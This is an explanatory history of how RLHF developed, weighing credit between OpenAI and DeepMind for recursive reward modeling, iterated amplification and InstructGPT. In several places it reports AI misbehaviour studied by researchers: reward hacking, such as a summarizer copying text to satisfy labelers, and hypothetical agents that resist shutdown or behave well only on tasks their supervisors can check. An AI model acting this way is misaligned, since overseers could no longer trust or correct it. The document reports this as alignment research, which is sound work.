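The Atari experiments relied heavily on earlier research at DeepMind. Christiano and colleagues used the same seven games as DeepMind's first Atari paper, from 2013. They took the design of the policy network from the 2015 follow-up, which Legg co-wrote, and also followed that paper in preparing the games for the agent. For example, they gave the agent four successive screen images at a time so that it could see which way things were moving.

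The Atari agents in the 2017 experiments learned with A2C, which derives from A3C, an algorithm that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues developed at DeepMind. Both are actor-critic methods, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. The 2017 experiments ran sixteen copies of the agent at once. In A2C all the copies update the shared network together, while in A3C each copy updates it without waiting for the others.

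The team used TRPO for the robots. TRPO limits how far a single update can change the policy, so that one misleading batch of experience can't ruin it. John Schulman, the lead author, and four coauthors published TRPO before OpenAI launched, but people often associate it with OpenAI because Schulman worked there by 2017.

OpenAI's main software contribution was Gym, a collection of tasks that share a common interface for agents. The eight robot tasks came from Gym, and the team also ran the Atari games through it. The underlying simulators, MuJoCo for robots and the Arcade Learning Environment for Atari, were older than OpenAI, and the neural networks ran on Google's TensorFlow.

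These tools deserve little weight in dividing credit for the paper itself, because all of them were public. OpenAI could have used A3C without coauthors at DeepMind, just as DeepMind could have used Gym. Practical experience with the tools deserves more weight. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that deep reinforcement learning was notoriously unstable, and that ten runs of the same agent with different random starting points could end at very different levels of performance. With only a few months available, people who had already made such systems work would have helped. Both labs had such people, but none of the authors describes who helped with what.

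Leike had also done related research. In 2016 he presented a workshop paper, written with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier, about agents that incur a penalty whenever they observe a reward. Such an agent must decide when seeing the reward is worth the penalty. The 2017 system had a similar problem in choosing which clips to show people. Ideally, it would have estimated how much each answer was likely to help and asked only the most useful questions.

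Christiano and colleagues cite the workshop paper for that ideal but leave it to future work. They compare their own cruder method to 2014 work on robot learning by Christian Daniel and colleagues. Leike was evidently thinking about the cost of feedback before the joint project, but no working part of the system came from his workshop paper. The proposal that Christiano and Amodei had helped write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was much closer to what the team built.

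## What was recursive reward modeling, and how much of it was DeepMind's idea?

The method in the 2017 paper works only if a person can tell which of two clips is better. Almost anyone can judge a backflip, but few people could compare two computer chip designs. In November 2018, six DeepMind researchers (Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg) published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for getting past this limit. Their central proposal, recursive reward modeling, is to train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge, then have those assistants help people judge harder tasks.

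The agenda looks like DeepMind's clearest claim to an idea of its own, since it had no authors from OpenAI. But Paul Christiano at OpenAI had been working on a very similar proposal and gave the DeepMind team detailed comments on theirs.

### One agent and one user

Leike's team began with the problem of how to build agents that do what their user intends, which they called the agent alignment problem. They considered only one agent serving one user, and set aside whose preferences should count, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent ought to disobey. They warned that success was not guaranteed and that the agenda was a list of questions to investigate, not a method ready to use.

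Like the 2017 system, their approach separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. Leike's team spelled out the advantages. Researchers can test the reward model by itself to find out whether the agent failed because it had the wrong goal or because it pursued the right one badly. They can also switch to better learning algorithms as these appear. And the user has to judge only the results, while the agent works out which of its actions led to them.

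Leike's team hoped to solve a whole class of safety problems at once. Researchers had described many ways in which an agent's incentives can go wrong. For example, it might stop people from switching it off, or take shortcuts whenever no supervisor is watching. The team argued that some reward function must rule all of this out. If acceptable behavior is possible at all, then a reward function that rewards the agent only while its whole history is acceptable will make acceptable behavior the best strategy. The argument is valid but doesn't establish much because, as the team acknowledged, it doesn't show that a network could learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

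The agenda therefore relies on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The team supported this mostly by analogy with neural networks that had learned to tell cats from dogs, even though nobody can write down exactly what the difference looks like.

The other assumption, which the backflip illustrated, is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Leike's team named yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, although checking usually gets easier if the user also asks for an explanation. Leike later added exceptions from cryptography. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

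Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, also looked for evidence in academic reviewing. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, which is roughly the conference's acceptance rate, would agree about 62 percent of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

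### How the recursion works

One of the agenda's examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. A user can't easily tell whether a paper is good by reading it. *Scalable agent alignment*, a set of slides by Leike (2019), divides that judgment into smaller questions: whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, whether the experiments are correct and whether the proofs are correct. An assistant handles each question, which is a narrower job than writing a paper. If an assistant's answer is still too hard for the user to judge, the user divides that judgment in the same way, until a person can judge every remaining job unaided.

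The user plans all this from the top down, but training runs from the bottom up, as Leike explained to the Future of Life Institute. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave an example that can serve as the lowest level, an assistant that finds bugs in code. Checking the experiments in a paper could then go like this:

1. An assistant learns to find bugs in the code for an experiment. The person judges each bug report. A report that names the faulty line, and an input that makes the code fail, is fairly easy to check without help.
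2. Another assistant learns to assess whether the experiments were done correctly. The person judges each assessment with the help of reports from the finished bug finder.
3. The main agent learns to write papers. The person judges each paper with the help of the assessment of its experiments and the other assistants' reports on its writing, novelty and proofs.

Ordinary reward modeling does the training at every level, with a reward model standing in for the person and any assistants.

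In the agenda's notation, agent A(k−1) helps the user judge the work of agent A(k), and the user trains A(1) without help. The helping agent always has a different task from the agent it helps to judge. Leike's team compared this to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, and get help from other teams to do it. Leike expected three to five levels to be enough for many tasks, with a human expert deciding how to divide up the judging. He thought agents might, much later, learn to propose the divisions themselves.

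Leike's team used logic to explain why assistants should extend the range of tasks. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent offers some work x, and the user applies a check φ(x), which the work either passes or fails. The agent is looking for an x that passes:

∃x φ(x)

Many hard puzzles have this form. Finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start can take extremely long, but checking a proposed route is quick. Now suppose an assistant looks for the most serious weakness, y, in the agent's work. The user checks whether y is a real weakness and judges the work accordingly. The agent then needs work that survives every possible objection:

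∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Each extra level of assistants adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. Since mathematicians can express almost any statement they care about with a finite number of these, the team concluded that the method might cover a very wide range of tasks.

Christiano called this analogy loose, because training doesn't really find the best x or the best y. For example, an assistant that overlooks a fatal flaw has not checked "all" objections. Leike's team at DeepMind credited the analogy to an earlier 2018 paper on AI systems that debate each other, by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI.

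### What could go wrong

Leike's team named five obstacles to scaling up reward modeling and ten possible remedies, most of which address more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | What it means | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People may not be able to afford enough judgments | Feedback throughout training; existing data; feedback at several levels of detail; natural language; uncertainty estimates; better inductive bias |
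| Feedback distribution | The reward model is unreliable in situations unlike those it trained on | Feedback throughout training; natural language; uncertainty estimates; better inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits mistakes in the reward model or interferes with how the system computes the reward | Feedback throughout training; feedback on behavior that hasn't happened; agents that plan ahead; limits on actions; adversarial training |
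| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Feedback on behavior that hasn't happened; agents that plan ahead; limits on actions; adversarial training |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent fails to learn the behavior it calls for | Adversarial training; uncertainty estimates; better inductive bias |

Several of these remedies are meant to catch bad behavior before it happens. People could describe dangers to the reward model in words, much as children learn about them from stories. An agent that plans ahead could have the reward model score its plans and drop low-scoring plans without trying them. In adversarial training, a separate agent searches for behavior that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so that people can correct the mistake.

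Inductive bias is a network's built-in tendency to generalize in particular ways. For instance, many networks extrapolate in straight lines far beyond their training data, so a reward model might give an extremely high or low score to anything very unlike that data. As for existing data, the team estimated that paying people to annotate every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.

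The team thought reward hacking might be the approach's greatest weakness. In DeepMind's experiments that year, agents trained against a fixed reward model had learned to raise the predicted score while their real score in the game collapsed.

Recursion adds another difficulty, because assistants' mistakes can get into the training of the agents above them. Suppose the judgment of a paper relies on five assistants, each of them right 95 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and any one mistake spoils the judgment, the judgment will be sound about 77 percent of the time. If each of the five relies in the same way on five more, all 30 must be right, and the figure drops to about 21 percent. This calculation is pessimistic because, as Leike's team suggested, several assistants could check the same point and others could look specifically for errors. But whether the method works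 at all depends on whether errors grow or shrink from level to level, and Leike told the Future of Life Institute in December 2019 that his team hadn't done much work on that question yet.

The divided judging also has to cover every aspect of the work. If nobody checks some aspect of a paper, the agent can do anything with that aspect. In his 2023 talk, Leike described a more worrying version of this problem, in which an AI system might become better than its supervisors at recognizing which tasks they can check, and then behave well only on those.

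The assistants may not help in some cases. Leike's 2022 essay describes a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes very well but can't explain its predictions. It could design a drug with side effects so slow that no trial would reveal them, and an assistant of similar ability couldn't explain the danger either. Leike accepted that recursive reward modeling wouldn't work well there. He proposed rejecting any work the system can't support with evidence, even though some of it would be good.

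Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, pointed to a gap in the agenda. He was commenting on Vika (2018), *New safety research agenda*, in which DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna announced the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Dai argued that people's judgment is sound only in fairly familiar conditions, and that a powerful AI system could change a user's surroundings until that judgment failed. Leike agreed that this was an important problem but considered it out of scope. Dai replied that unless researchers solved it, they could hardly define what it means to align an agent with a user. The criticism is fair, because the recursion is meant to take people beyond what they can judge by themselves.

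### Was it already Christiano's idea?

Christiano's proposal was called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described it in October 2018, a month before DeepMind's agenda came out. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into subquestions, giving each one to a copy of the current model, and combining the answers. The model then learns to give the same final answer in one step, and the person uses the improved model to answer harder questions in the next round.

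At first the model's answers are useless, and the person can answer only the easiest questions. The model learns to answer those, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones by dividing them into easy pieces, and the process repeats with harder questions. If all goes well, the model comes to approximate a very large team of copies of the person working together.

Leike's team illustrated this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person might break it into how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long shops and households keep them. In amplification, the model learns to produce the answer these steps lead to. With recursive reward modeling, the agent could reach its estimate in any way. Assistants might then help the person judge the estimate by checking the agent's population figure or looking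 for a gap in its explanation.

The main technical difference is therefore what people divide up. In the usual version of amplification they divide up the task, while in recursive reward modeling they divide up only the judging. This has several consequences:

- **Room for surprises.** An agent that trains on judgments can find a solution that no person would have thought of, like AlphaGo's Move 37. A model that imitates people's reasoning stays closer to what they would have done, though it can become faster and more consistent.
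- **Dependence on easy judging.** Recursive reward modeling needs judging to be easier than doing. Imitating people's reasoning depends on this much less.
- **Trust.** Leike's team accepted that imitating an expert's reasoning aims to produce systems that are easier to understand and trust. They doubted that it would be as economical.
- **Kind of system.** Leike wanted to train agents that act in the world. He told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI and Ought, a nonprofit working on related methods, talked more about systems that answer questions.

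These differences separate recursive reward modeling from only one version of amplification. Christiano and colleagues had the model imitate answers because that simplified their experiments. They expected that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from the person and the helpers, and train the model to maximize it.

Christiano had also publicly described such a version in March 2017, 20 months before DeepMind's agenda. In that scheme, a person who has plenty of time and can consult the current agent thousands of times makes better judgments than either could alone. A reward function learned from those judgments is used to train a stronger agent, which becomes the person's next assistant. DeepMind's recursive reward modeling has the same core, and differs mostly in having each assistant help with a particular part of the judging.

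On the Alignment Forum, Dai asked whether DeepMind's agenda was a subset of Christiano's. He was glad that Christiano's ideas might get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind didn't seem to have a separate approach that could have succeeded if Christiano's failed.

Leike's reply began "I'm not entirely sure." He wrote that when his team developed their ideas, they had understood amplification quite differently, as the imitation of expert reasoning. They described it that way in the agenda after consulting Christiano and Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller. By the time of his reply, he understood amplification as a framework so broad that it seemed to include debate and even AlphaGo, and he couldn't easily see what it left out.

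Christiano then explained that he used the term for any training procedure that alternates between making an agent more capable, usually by letting it work with a person or with copies of itself, and training a new, faster agent to match the result. Recursive reward modeling fits this description, he wrote, "though my understanding is that it was arrived at mostly independently." He thought people would probably use procedures of this form even if they had never read his work. He also wrote that he had meant the concept as a tool for analysis, not as a way to claim credit, and hoped he hadn't made it harder for others to get credit.

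Christiano had the strongest rival claim to the idea, so his support for the view that DeepMind reached it independently deserves a good deal of weight. But he could report only his impression of how another team had worked, and he qualified it with "mostly". He and Leike had written the 2017 paper together, and the two labs were in regular contact. In the agenda's acknowledgments, Leike's team thanked people at OpenAI for discussions and listed Christiano first among those who gave detailed feedback. Dai pointed out that Christiano had already written a post proposing to apply reward modeling recursively, and asked whether Leike's team had missed it, but nobody in the thread answered him.

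Leike's team probably worked out the details for themselves, in a community where the general idea was already familiar. In the agenda, they call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification and cite Christiano's October paper for it. So Christiano has priority for the idea of using trained agents to help people judge stronger ones. DeepMind can claim a particular version, with a clear rule that people divide up the judging and leave the agent free to do the task in its own way.

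DeepMind has a stronger claim to credit for bringing these ideas together. Before the agenda, the known problems with learned rewards, the possible remedies and the ideas for supervising harder tasks were scattered across dozens of papers. Leike's team collected them and showed which remedy might help with which problem. They described their contribution as combining existing work into "one coherent narrative".

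DeepMind deserves credit for putting people to work on the idea, even though Christiano had it first. Leike's team described the agenda as ready for experiments, since researchers could hide an existing game's score from an agent, then use that score to generate synthetic feedback and to check what the reward model had learned. By December 2019 Leike was leading an agent alignment team at DeepMind whose job was to work out how to scale reward modeling.

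### What came of it

DeepMind had not yet tried out the recursive part in December 2019, when Leike told the Future of Life Institute that it was still "only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the time, and few tasks were both. He considered chess, with an assistant coloring the squares under attack to help an amateur decide whether a position is checkmate. But computers already played chess extremely well, so success would not have impressed anyone.

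OpenAI was slightly ahead in experiments, though only on toy problems. Christiano and colleagues had tested amplification on five of them, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as efficiently as one trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide up a question rather than tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program divided up the questions, so the experiments didn't test whether people could divide up real ones.

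Language models provided better test tasks. Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, and that year a team there that included him and Christiano trained a model to summarize whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the entire book. People could judge a higher-level summary by comparing it with the summaries below it, without reading the book. For about 5 percent of the books, the model's summaries were as good as those written by people.

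This was an early working example of AI output helping people judge a larger task. The team divided up both the task and the judging, which is typical of amplification, and trained the model on human feedback, as in recursive reward modeling. Because it draws on both lines of work, and Leike and Christiano were both authors, it doesn't establish who deserves credit for the idea.

OpenAI's 2022 work on self-critique is more closely connected to the DeepMind agenda. Researchers trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries, and people with access to its critiques found 50 percent more flaws than people without them. The critiques helped with summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had planted a subtle mistake.

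The planted mistakes were useful because they gave the researchers a known flaw to look for. Leike recommended the same approach for harder tasks. Researchers would take a real answer, add a flaw to it, and show each evaluator either the original or the altered version, with or without an assistant's help. They could then measure how much the assistant helps, even when nobody can fully judge the original answer.

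Leike himself linked the self-critique result to recursive reward modeling, writing in his 2022 essay that it had increased his optimism about the approach "a lot". But he suggested that the improvement might partly reflect careless reviewers. Judging a summary isn't very hard for people, and the experiment didn't use assistants to train other assistants. The result supports the claim that AI can help people judge, but it doesn't show how errors build up over several levels.

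The researchers also compared how well a model could recognize flaws with how well it could describe them. A large gap would mean the model could detect problems its critiques left out. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models got larger, which Leike found worrying.

By then OpenAI's alignment plan had three parts: improving RLHF, using AI to help people evaluate AI, and eventually having AI do alignment research. Leike gave recursive reward modeling an important role in the plan, but a smaller one than in 2018. The aim of the DeepMind agenda was to find methods that would keep working for agents far beyond human ability in many fields. In 2022 he wrote that recursive reward modeling wouldn't scale indefinitely, but that it only had to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems doing alignment research, and those systems could then look for something better.

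In 2024 OpenAI researchers, including Leike, presented CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code. When the code contained mistakes that a language model had made naturally, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT resembles the bug finder in Leike's talk, and the study again covered only one level of assistance. Leike moved to Anthropic the same year to continue working on scalable oversight.

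DeepMind's agenda therefore influenced these projects largely through Leike. OpenAI's team also had its own reasons to build such assistants, since Christiano's proposals also included them. If Leike wasn't involved in a piece of research, its resemblance to the agenda is weak evidence that it came from there. In 2023 he told Filan that scalable oversight was a portfolio of ways to use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, and that recursive reward modeling was one example, along with debate and amplification.

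Debate came from OpenAI and was public about six months before DeepMind's 2018 agenda. Two copies of a model argue about a question and a person picks the winner. Each copy can win by exposing the other's mistakes, much as an assistant exposes mistakes in recursive reward modeling. This similarity, along with debate's prominent place in Google DeepMind's later work on scalable oversight, can wrongly suggest that debate was DeepMind's idea.

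## How did OpenAI bring the method to language models?

Christiano wanted to try the method on language models as soon as the 2017 paper was done. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he writes that he thought language was the most important domain for studying both RLHF and alignment. He hoped to finish a first version by mid-2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification by the end of that year. Both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

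OpenAI's staff did nearly all of the work that followed, and none of the three main papers lists a DeepMind author. DeepMind contributed mostly through ideas the papers cite and through one researcher who changed employers.

### A false start, then GPT-2

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Transformers, which underlie the GPT models and can look back directly at any earlier word, were not yet available.

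Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano recalls that Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the right thing to work on. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build a lot of infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the language model the team would use. The team's first results appeared in September 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues).

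OpenAI may have built GPT-2 partly because it wanted to use RLHF. Amodei later said, in a recorded conversation with former OpenAI colleagues, that the whole reason for scaling these models up was that smaller ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. The *‘preference learning’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists a 2025 item by Lang on this remark under the heading "RLHF As Motivation for OpenAI Scaling GPT-2".

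"The whole reason" is probably too strong. Another speaker in the same conversation added that Amodei's safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends. Amodei was recalling events from years earlier, and he now runs a company that presents itself as safety-minded, so he has some reason to remember scaling as safety work. But his remark is consistent with the failed LSTM prototype and with Christiano's admission that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they actually needed. If Amodei is even partly right, credit for the training method is hard to separate from credit for the models it improved.

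### From clips to text

A language model is already a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which it picks after assigning a probability to every possible token. OpenAI could therefore keep the basic loop of the 2017 system, but it had to change several parts.

The robots and game-playing agents had begun by acting at random. A language model that did the same would write gibberish, and people would learn nothing by comparing two samples. OpenAI instead started from a model already trained to predict text from the web. In the later papers, the model then learned to imitate good answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Because judging a text requires understanding it, the reward model also starts from a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single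 number.

People compare complete answers to the same prompt. That makes them easier to compare than the Atari clips, which usually began in different situations. The 2017 reward model scored every step of a clip and added up the scores, whereas the one for text gives a single score to the whole answer. The Bradley-Terry formula still turns scores into predicted choices. Ziegler and colleagues extended it to four options, since a person who has read a long prompt may as well judge several answers to it:

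P(b is best) = exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

Here r(1) to r(4) are the reward model's scores for the four answers, and b is one of them.

OpenAI did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO that Schulman and others at the lab had published in 2017. Like TRPO, it keeps each update small.

Small steps can still add up to a long journey, however, so the team added a penalty for ending up too far from the original model. PPO then maximizes this adjusted reward:

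R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would give it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, and the new model is 1,000 times as likely to write it as the original was. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with β at 0.1, the value the team used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.69 and the adjusted reward is 1.31. A factor of 1,000 can come from modest changes, since a 24-token passage becomes that much more likely if each token becomes about a third more likely.

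Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and so researchers usually call this the KL penalty. Its effect is clearest in the policy that would maximize the adjusted reward exactly:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy reweights the original model's probabilities by score. If the original model was equally likely to write two answers and one scores a point higher, that answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with β at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with β at 0.1. With no penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely the original model was to write it.

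In practice that answer tends to be nonsense that exploits the reward model's mistakes. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a test of writing cheerful prose, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the model's text close to the kind the reward model was trained to judge. In the cheerful-prose task, the labelers judged only style, so the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

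Ziegler and colleagues say they followed two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in using KL control, so neither OpenAI nor DeepMind gets the main credit for this part of the method. The first paper, from 2017, used KL control while fine-tuning a sequence model with rewards based on music theory. The second, from 2019, applied the approach to people's implicit preferences in dialogue. Neither shares an author with the 2017 preference paper by OpenAI and DeepMind. RLHF for language models therefore added to their joint method, and KL control, one of the parts that made it workable, came from other people.

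### Cheerful prose and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the two easier tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labelers chose among four continuations. For one task they picked the most positive and happy continuation, and for the other the most vividly descriptive. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 choices did no better.

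The researchers also compared the cheerful model with one trained on an automatic measure of sentiment, which they had built from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77 percent of cases, so people's judgments contained something that the automatic measure did not capture.

For summarization, the team collected 60,000 labels each for Reddit posts and for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to those written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. A program that copied the first three sentences of each text did slightly better than the model.

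Copying made it easy for the model to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of its news summaries and found 29 free of unsupported statements, compared with 19 for a model that had only imitated human summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements but didn't mention copying, and labelers could work quickly if they just checked whether a sentence appeared in the original. The 96 percent figure is therefore evidence that the training worked, but also that the team had trained for the wrong thing. The model satisfied the labelers without doing what the researchers wanted, which is reward hacking, as in CoastRunners.

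The team blamed this partly on collecting labels while the model was training. The 2017 paper had found such continuing feedback important, and it also helped with summaries, where labelers preferred the resulting models about 65 percent of the time over models trained only on early samples. But it complicated the software and left little time to check the labels. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future labels in large batches, retraining between batches.

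OpenAI's researchers also reported that a programming change had accidentally reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write what labelers disliked, still in fluent English. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

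### Summaries people preferred to their own

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed most of these problems in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by using larger models and better labels. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and were related to GPT-3, OpenAI's next language model. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In the 2019 project, where labelers chose among four options, they had agreed with researchers less than half the time.

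The new team collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of Reddit summaries. It judged each model by how often labelers preferred its summaries to those written by the posts' authors. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

Some of this advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points, but the larger one still won about 65 percent of the time. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had learned from human-written news summaries, even though it hadn't trained on any news articles.

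The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the best use of the labelers' time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that, because labeling took thousands of hours, they couldn't compare their method with spending the same effort on collecting excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Training the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days.

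They also tested the effect of optimizing too hard for the learned reward by training a series of models against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually a higher score meant a summary that people liked less. The KL penalty delays this problem but doesn't prevent it. Schulman said on the podcast TalkRL that training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors, which is worse than encountering unfamiliar text by chance.

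### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the same recipe from summarization to almost anything a customer might ask for. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. The new models, called InstructGPT, were meant to do what the user wanted.

The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing their own prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Later the team took most prompts from people using early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Training had three steps:

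1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was much faster than showing pairs.
3. The model from the first step trained with PPO against the reward model on about 31,000 more prompts, with no further human labels.

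This training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, which gives the full objective:

average of [r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of [ln π(z)]

The first part is the adjusted reward from 2019, except that the penalty now measures distance from π_SFT, the model trained to imitate the contractors. In the second part, z is a piece of ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, and the model scores higher if it still predicts such text well. The number γ sets the weight of this part. Adding it recovered most of the lost performance.

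In the best-known result, labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included some examples of the task. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT added made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

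The small InstructGPT model responded to instructions with answers more reliably than GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size, but it was not more capable overall. Most of the test prompts were requests like those InstructGPT's users sent. GPT-3 did no better on prompts written for GPT-3, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the result. On a test of truthfulness, however, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

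Reinforcement learning also deserves only part of the credit, because imitating the contractors' answers had already improved GPT-3 a great deal. Labelers preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73 percent of the time, which is the fairest measure of what the comparisons added. The gain is large, but smaller than you would expect from the headline figures.

The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, not counting failed experiments or the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

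"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" openly describes whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. Most of the contractors who supplied the training data were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A separate group who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned the first group's quirks. InstructGPT usually followed harmful requests, and when users asked for offensive text, it wrote more offensive text than GPT-3 did.

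### DeepMind in the bylines and references

Everyone who wrote these papers did the work at OpenAI. Christiano, Brown and Amodei, the entire OpenAI half of the 2017 team, coauthored the 2019 paper. Christiano led the team for the 2020 paper, which Amodei also coauthored. None of the DeepMind researchers from the 2017 team coauthored either paper, although Ziegler and colleagues thank Leike, who was still at DeepMind, for his comments on the 2019 paper.

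DeepMind has a larger role in the references, but mainly as a source of aims. All three papers cite the joint work from 2017 and 2018 and DeepMind's agenda on reward modeling. Ziegler and colleagues argue that recursive reward modeling, like debate and amplification, will need AI systems that can explain themselves to people. They present their work on language as a step toward that. Ouyang and colleagues take their definition of alignment, acting in accordance with the user's intentions, from the DeepMind agenda.

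The papers cite other sources for their techniques. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to research on ranking search results, and Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows the two earlier OpenAI papers. Ouyang's method also has a precedent in the second joint paper, from 2018, which combined human demonstrations with comparisons in Atari games. That gives DeepMind some claim to the idea of using both kinds of data, though imitating examples before further training was also common in language research.

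Researchers outside both labs were using a similar method. A paper by Florian Böhm and colleagues, also from 2019, learned a reward from only about 2,500 human-rated summaries and then trained a model on that reward. Ziegler and colleagues describe the paper as concurrent work.

### Who moved where

By early 2021 the people who had developed RLHF were spread across several organizations.

| Person | Move | Connection with RLHF |
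|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Joined OpenAI in mid-2017; later left for DeepMind | Started the team that first applied RLHF to GPT-2 |
| Dario Amodei | Left OpenAI to help found Anthropic | Coauthor of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers |
| Tom Brown | Left OpenAI to help found Anthropic | Coauthor of the 2017 and 2019 papers |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI at the start of 2021; then at the Alignment Research Center | Led the team after Irving |
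| Jan Leike | Left DeepMind for OpenAI in January 2021 | Took over the team from Christiano |

After these moves, Leike was the only one of the 2017 paper's six authors working at OpenAI, and he had worked on the paper at DeepMind. The three who had worked on it at OpenAI had all left. Meanwhile, Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he went on to work on its chatbot Sparrow. Anyone who credits DeepMind with Leike's work at OpenAI should, by the same reasoning, credit OpenAI with some of Irving's work at DeepMind.

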